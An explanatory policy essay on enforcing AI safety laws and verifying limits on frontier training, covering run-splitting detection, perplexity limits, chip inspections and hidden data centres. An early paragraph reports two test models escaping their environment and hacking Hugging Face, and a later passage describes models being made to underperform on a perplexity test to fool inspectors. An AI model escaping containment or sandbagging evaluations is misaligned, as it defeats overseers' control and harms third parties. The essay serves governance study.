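In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework promised for models with that level of hacking ability. This is the best-known alleged breach of SB 53, and it became public without an inspector, a leak or a subpoena. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied any violation. The two sides disagreed about what the framework required, and the watchdog argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, summarized SB 53's requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

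The Midas Project could make its case because OpenAI had published its framework and an account of how it had handled the model. If OpenAI had disclosed less about the model, the accusation would have been much harder to make. This is a problem for any law that relies on disclosure, because the companies that disclose the most are the easiest to accuse.

A more serious event occurred in late July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not breach SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the event fell outside California's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. The legislature had earlier narrowed several categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. Under SB 53, a loss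 of control must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Better detection would not have helped the state, because OpenAI knew what had happened and had no duty to report it.

### Runs split to stay below a threshold

Cloud companies rent out much of the computing power used for training, and they could report large jobs to the authorities, as employers report wages to tax agencies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require them to, and the AI Act places its duties on model providers. A developer could defeat a simple reporting rule by splitting one run into jobs that each stay below the threshold.

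Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect this. They assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies identify their customers, and that they share information on large jobs with one another or with a regulator. For each job, the cloud company would compare three quantities with set limits:

- the total number of operations the hardware could perform during the job
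- the number of operations per second
- the speed of the connections between the machines

A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds one or two counts as potential training. The system then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs. For example, a developer might divide a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations into 20 jobs of 6 × 10²⁴, each continuing from the partly trained model the last one produced. Each job is far below the legal threshold of 10²⁶ but above the limit of about 10²⁴ that Seferis and Fist suggest for a single job, so the system flags all 20 and finds that together they exceed the threshold. The system also adds up jobs that run at the same time if they exchange a lot of data, because the parts of a divided run normally have to keep sending one another updates. Disguising the work as something else doesn't help the developer much, since fake activity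 can only add to the three quantities.

A developer could still run the jobs very slowly. The limit on operations per second is meant to make any undetected run take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10²⁶ operations to take three years, the limit would have to be about 10¹⁸ operations per second.

Seferis and Fist conclude from argument alone that detection is probably feasible. They did not test the system on real or simulated jobs, so they have no figures for missed runs or false alarms, and they note that the public records of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. False alarms could be common. A thousand H100s at full speed perform about 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ operations in twelve days, so the system would flag a company that rented them just to run a finished model. Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary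 inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. However, many more companies can afford to rent a thousand chips.

The system would miss runs whose parts barely communicate. Researchers have cut the communication between separate sites by a factor of about 500, though only for small models on four servers of eight chips each. The system also checks one customer at a time, so it depends on cloud companies noticing when several customers are fronts for the same developer. It would not cover developers that train in their own data centres, because no cloud company would be involved to report them.

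### METR's audit of Anthropic

Auditors can examine evidence that is not visible from outside a company. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to internal data on how fast its research was progressing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR concluded that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

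METR depended on Anthropic for access and still contradicted it in public, which is some reassurance about invited auditors. But readers can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public trusting METR instead of Anthropic. Regulators could at least ask to see the full version. Similarly, SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires but makes them keep the unredacted text for five years.

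Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company said it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, so the timing doesn't prove that the audit prompted the statement.

The audit concerned the pace of research, so it reveals little about whether an auditor would find a hidden training run. It was also voluntary, and a company with something to hide can decline. California has begun to regulate auditors through new laws that include a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (18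 November 2026), the Governor of California's administration also recommends mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, which would let auditors examine a model before it is finished. The legislature has not yet acted on this recommendation.

### The record on voluntary commitments

Before these laws existed, governments relied on promises. In 2023 leading AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect model weights (a model's parameters) from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public behaviour in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

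These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent security that kept quiet about it would score zero. Security is also the topic companies have the best reasons to keep quiet about. The low scores therefore mean that outsiders can't confirm that the companies kept their promises, but they don't prove that the companies broke them.

Companies can also drop their promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unilateral commitments to pause development. SB 53 partly addresses this by making large developers liable to a penalty for breaking their own frameworks, which used to be only pledges. But a developer still writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Downs and colleagues would expect such developers to promise mainly what they already intended to do.

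### Choosing what to measure

One advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it. But compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and it is becoming less reliable. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both the American and the European thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models already fell below California's threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

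On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which developers could pass only after showing adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each token before seeing it. If it gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually appear, its perplexity is

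(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity would help enforcement because an inspector with access to a finished model could measure it directly, without reconstructing months of computation from the developer's records. Splitting the training run would not change the result. Perplexity would also reflect gains from more efficient training methods, which a compute threshold misses.

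Jared Kaplan of Anthropic responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at tasks such as programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

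The risk of gaming is serious because a developer under such a limit would want its model to look worse than it is, and a low score is easier to fake than a high one. The developer could train the model to predict the test passages badly while leaving its useful skills intact, or give the inspector a weaker model than the one its own staff use. Keeping the test passages secret would make the first trick harder. To prevent the second, the inspector would need a way to confirm which model the company's computers are running.

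## Proposals to detect forbidden training, and how much detection would be enough

To enforce a limit on training without relying on a developer's word, inspectors would have to find out what thousands of chips have been computing. No government can do this yet. Most current proposals build on the design in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper named after a language model from Google's DeepMind. Shavit assumes that a company or state would break the rule only if it could still appear to comply. The design has three parts.

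During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights in memory. In Shavit's proposal, the chip's built-in software copies those weights to storage at random moments, about once every ten days in one example, and records a hash of them, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change at all. The moments have to be random because the owner could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

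To explain the snapshots, developers store the training data, the settings and copies of the model taken at intervals during every run. Inspectors pick a few intervals, repeat the training from one copy to the next, and check that the result roughly matches the later copy. They do this on a small, isolated group of computers that both sides trust, so the inspectors never see the data or the model. A developer who refuses to take part, or can't account for a snapshot, comes under suspicion.

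Governments would also track chips from the factory to the owner, so that nobody could train on chips the inspectors don't know about. Because an owner with physical access could disable the software, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips for tampering.

Shavit presented this as a set of problems still to be solved. The hardest is telling a true training record from a forged one, since researchers have already forged records that passed earlier checks. Chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip is training a model. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt.

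### How many chips to check

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If a share s of the chips took part and inspectors check n at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

This is Stigler's formula for repeated offences, applied to chips instead of years. If owners misuse 1% of the chips, 100 checks give a 63% chance of catching at least one, and 300 give 95%. If they misuse 0.1%, 300 checks give only a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

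The total number of chips matters even though it isn't in the formula, because a run of a given size needs a smaller share of a larger stock. Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. A run of about 10²⁶ operations would require 60 if there are 100,000 H100s and about 6,000 if there are ten million. With ten million chips, a run the size of GPT-3's in 2020, about 3 × 10²³ operations, would require 2.4 million.

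Shavit also estimated that catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimate covers only examining chips, not checking training records, and it assumes a complete register.

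Suppose that owners misuse 10,000 of a million chips and inspectors make 300 checks. Three kinds of problem reduce their chance of success:

| Problem | Chance of finding a misused chip |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Nine in ten of the misused chips are missing from the register | 26% |
| A check recognises misuse only one time in ten | 26% |
| Advance warning lets owners hide the evidence before nine in ten checks | 26% |

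Each problem has about the same effect as cutting the number of checks from 300 to 30, so inspectors could make up for it by doing ten times as many. But no number of checks helps if all the misused chips are missing from the register, if the owner always gets a warning in time, or if a trick fools every check. An owner who finds a trick that works will presumably use it on every chip. Shavit's permanent record of snapshots makes advance warning less useful, because the owner can't undo the record without tampering.

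Checks can also raise false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one compliant chip in a thousand, 232,000 checks a year will produce about 232 false alarms. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a mismatch doesn't show whether cheating or a technical fault caused it. If governments treated every fault as cheating, an agreement would soon collapse, but if they excused faults too easily, cheats could blame malfunctions. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure in which the chips' owner discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear, but leaves the details open.

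### Checking chips without trusting them

Rival states may not trust chips to record their own activity, so later proposals add other sources of evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

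Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several would reinforce one another. Three layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch seven in eight if they fail independently. The layers that depend on people may fail together, because a government that can frighten its staff into silence weakens both interviews and whistleblowing. Yet states could use these layers soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially.

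Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise concluded that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development. But they note that physical access can often replace advanced technology. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras. They can also restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data that training requires. Scher and Thiergart think restricting connections this way would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment.

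Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a system that needs no new AI chips. Devices on the network cables record hashes of everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, while the owner keeps the data. The inspecting state later picks hashes at random. The owner must then feed the matching data into a sealed set of computers inside the data centre, which repeat the computation and report whether it followed the rules. The set contains at least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspecting state and one by a third party. It releases a result only if all the computers agree.

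Cankaya aims for a system that states could install within weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. The proposal is still a working draft, published to attract criticism. Open questions include how to install the devices securely and how to monitor the connections inside a training cluster, which carry far more data than those that serve users. A related design is closer to being tested: *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) estimates that a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

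Sensors on the power supply might be simpler. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a detector to the current that a chip drew while it was idle or running a finished model, then tested it on training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. This is encouraging, because Scher and Thiergart had thought it would probably be difficult to tell workloads apart by power use.

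The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, 10,000 sensors would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work, and if the owner corrupts that recording, the detector can miss training without any sign that something is wrong.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, use mathematical proofs that show a statement is true without revealing anything else. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the data, the starting weights and the model's design. During training it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while devices on the network keep an independent record. An auditor picks steps of the run, and the developer proves that those steps followed the declared procedure.

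Baker and colleagues earlier reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the developer's extra cost at 2% to 10% and expect a working proof of concept in about 36 months. Their cost estimate combines measurements of some components with projections for others, and they list thirteen unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models depend on one or more of these.

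Only a "small group of engineers" is working on such technology, according to *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). David (in Somerville) (2026), writing as a non-expert in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, judged on 1 December that the tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down. That is plausible, because inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power much more easily than they can confirm what it is computing. Governments need the technical methods mainly for agreements that let permitted work continue.

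### Data centres that nobody has declared

A secret data centre would escape all these devices. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research and considers secret data centres the hardest challenge.

Production records limit how large such a centre could be. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Researchers could probably trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were H100s, one in a hundred would be enough for a training run at the threshold in the American state laws. Ten thousand H100s working at 40% of full speed would reach that threshold, 10²⁶ operations, in under ten months.

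Electricity use can reveal the largest sites. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, as much as a small city. But 10,000 would need only about 13 megawatts, which a large factory might also use.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses satellite images, official documents and models of cooling equipment to estimate how much power American data centres can supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods. Most successes with these methods have involved sites whose owners weren't hiding them, and a government running a secret project would publish no planning documents. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but that nobody could rule it out with full confidence.

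Scher and Thiergart therefore expect tracking chips to be more reliable than searching for buildings. TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so governments could count new chips as they leave the factory. Chips that smugglers have already moved would be harder to find.

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find secret projects. The US financial regulator's whistleblower programme offers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who report secret AI projects, and asylum for them and their families.

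The sampling formula also gives a rough estimate of how the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 200 employees has an independent 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 employees it is 18%. The real chance per person may be far lower in a closed state. The Soviet biological weapons programme, despite its many employees, ran for well over a decade before Pasechnik defected. If AI systems take over most of the research, a secret project will also need fewer people who could talk.

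Few people have estimated how soon outsiders would discover a secret AI project, so nuclear history is the closest guide. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, roughly two years after work on it began. Israel found and destroyed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007, about six years after construction started. This record omits projects that nobody has found, so the typical delay may be longer. Since a large training run takes months, even a two-year delay could leave time for several.

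### What would count as enough

Nuclear inspectors have a working definition of how much detection is enough. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material in time, and to deter states through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The time allowed depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into part of a weapon, and is one month for separated plutonium. The agency's sampling plans also set a probability of detection, which has ranged from 90% down to 20% for less sensitive checks.

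Shavit's example has a counterpart for each of these:

| | Nuclear safeguards | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 8 kg of plutonium | A set number of operations, such as 10²⁵ |
| Time | One month | 30 days after the run ends |
| Probability | Up to 90% | 90% |

The quantity is harder to fix for computation than for plutonium, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes little from year to year, while the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If governments lowered the threshold threefold every year to keep up, the number of inspections would have to triple each year too. After three years, Shavit's 232 inspectors would become more than 6,000, even if the number and speed of chips stayed the same. Shavit's figures also apply only to runs at least twice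 the size of the threshold, because a snapshot is incriminating only if the chip took it after the run had passed the limit.

Late detection is a problem because a finished model is much easier to copy than plutonium. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Training may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few are enough to run the finished model. Detection 30 days after a run ends could still lead to punishment, but it might be too late to prevent the model from being used. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold below the legal one so that inspectors can catch a run before it finishes.

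How likely detection needs to be depends on its purpose. By Becker's formula, a 50% chance of exposure deters a government that would lose more than twice as much from exposure as it would gain from the forbidden model. Rival governments also care about what happens if deterrence fails. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, considered verification effective if it revealed a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the violator the benefit. A 90% chance of discovering a training run a month after it ends might be enough for deterrence but fail Nitze's test, because the violator could already have benefited from the model.

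A high probability of detecting breaches at declared sites also does not imply a high probability of detecting them elsewhere. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while the country pursued a secret weapons programme. They learned the extent of that programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. A treaty on AI training would need separate detection probabilities for known and hidden chips, and the sampling formula gives only the probability for known chips.

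Some rules might nevertheless achieve a lot with little detection. Scher considers a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Governments might want one because a limit on computation alone would let training methods keep improving. About half the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. Yet Scher guesses that outlawing such research would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because investors would withdraw and most companies and researchers obey the law.

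Scher calls this figure speculative, but the direction is believable. Export controls also constrain large, visible companies much more than they constrain smugglers. A secret state project is different, because the government that is supposed to enforce the ban would be breaking it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments may refuse inspections even if they intend to comply. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it endangers the state being monitored. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely show, they can't make a deal, although both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

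The test ban talks show how such a conflict can end. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive ban differed on one number, the yearly quota of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union, which suspected that inspectors would spy, offered three. That summer they agreed to ban tests everywhere except underground, where it was hardest to tell an explosion from an earthquake without inspectors. This fits the pattern Downs and colleagues describe, in which states that can't enforce a demanding rule choose a weaker one.

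The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even basic facts about AI computers, such as their location or capacity, could expose other strategic secrets. Telling inspectors where a country's chips are could also give an adversary targets to bomb. The inspectors' equipment may be a risk too, since it handles valuable models. Cankaya argues that inspectors needn't block every secret channel out of a monitored data centre if they make the channels too slow to support hidden work. How slow that is remains an open question. The sealed computers that examine the owner's data need stricter protection, because leaking even a few bits could matter.

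Hashes, sealed computers and mathematical proofs are all meant to reduce what inspectors learn without reducing what they can verify. If they work, they would allow agreements that Coe and Vaynman's theory would otherwise rule out. Experts disagree widely about whether they will work. The UN board reports estimates for verification built into hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

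These methods would also do little to ease searches for undeclared sites, because inspectors would have to enter places that a government says have nothing to do with AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand short-notice inspections of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. As Scher notes, no member has ever demanded such an inspection.

### Whether the chance to verify will last

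Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to verify limits on AI before they decide to use that ability. As chips spread to more owners, a register of them becomes harder to complete. Better methods of distributed training would let small, scattered clusters do the work of one large data centre, and more efficient training would reduce the number of chips needed. If someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch the far greater number of machines that could run it.

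Barnett rates these changes by how easily governments could reverse them. States that refuse inspections can change their minds, but it would be hard to recover scattered chips and almost impossible to undo advances in training methods or recall a published model. Since nobody can say in advance where the point of no return is, Barnett recommends acting early by registering existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, and funding research on monitoring.

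Without a known point of no return, this argument for acting early would apply equally well at any time, and events could never prove it wrong. Some current conditions also favour inspectors. Barnett acknowledges that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres and that a handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips. Shavit expected the largest training runs to remain detectable with few inspections for the foreseeable future, because they would use more and more chips.

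But that applies only to the most advanced models at any given time. A government worried about a fixed level of danger has to detect smaller runs each year. Barnett's case is stronger for a rule with that aim than for one aimed at the most advanced models, where inspectors can keep looking for large runs. It is strongest for the chip register, because every chip transferred without a record adds to the number that inspectors would later have to find.
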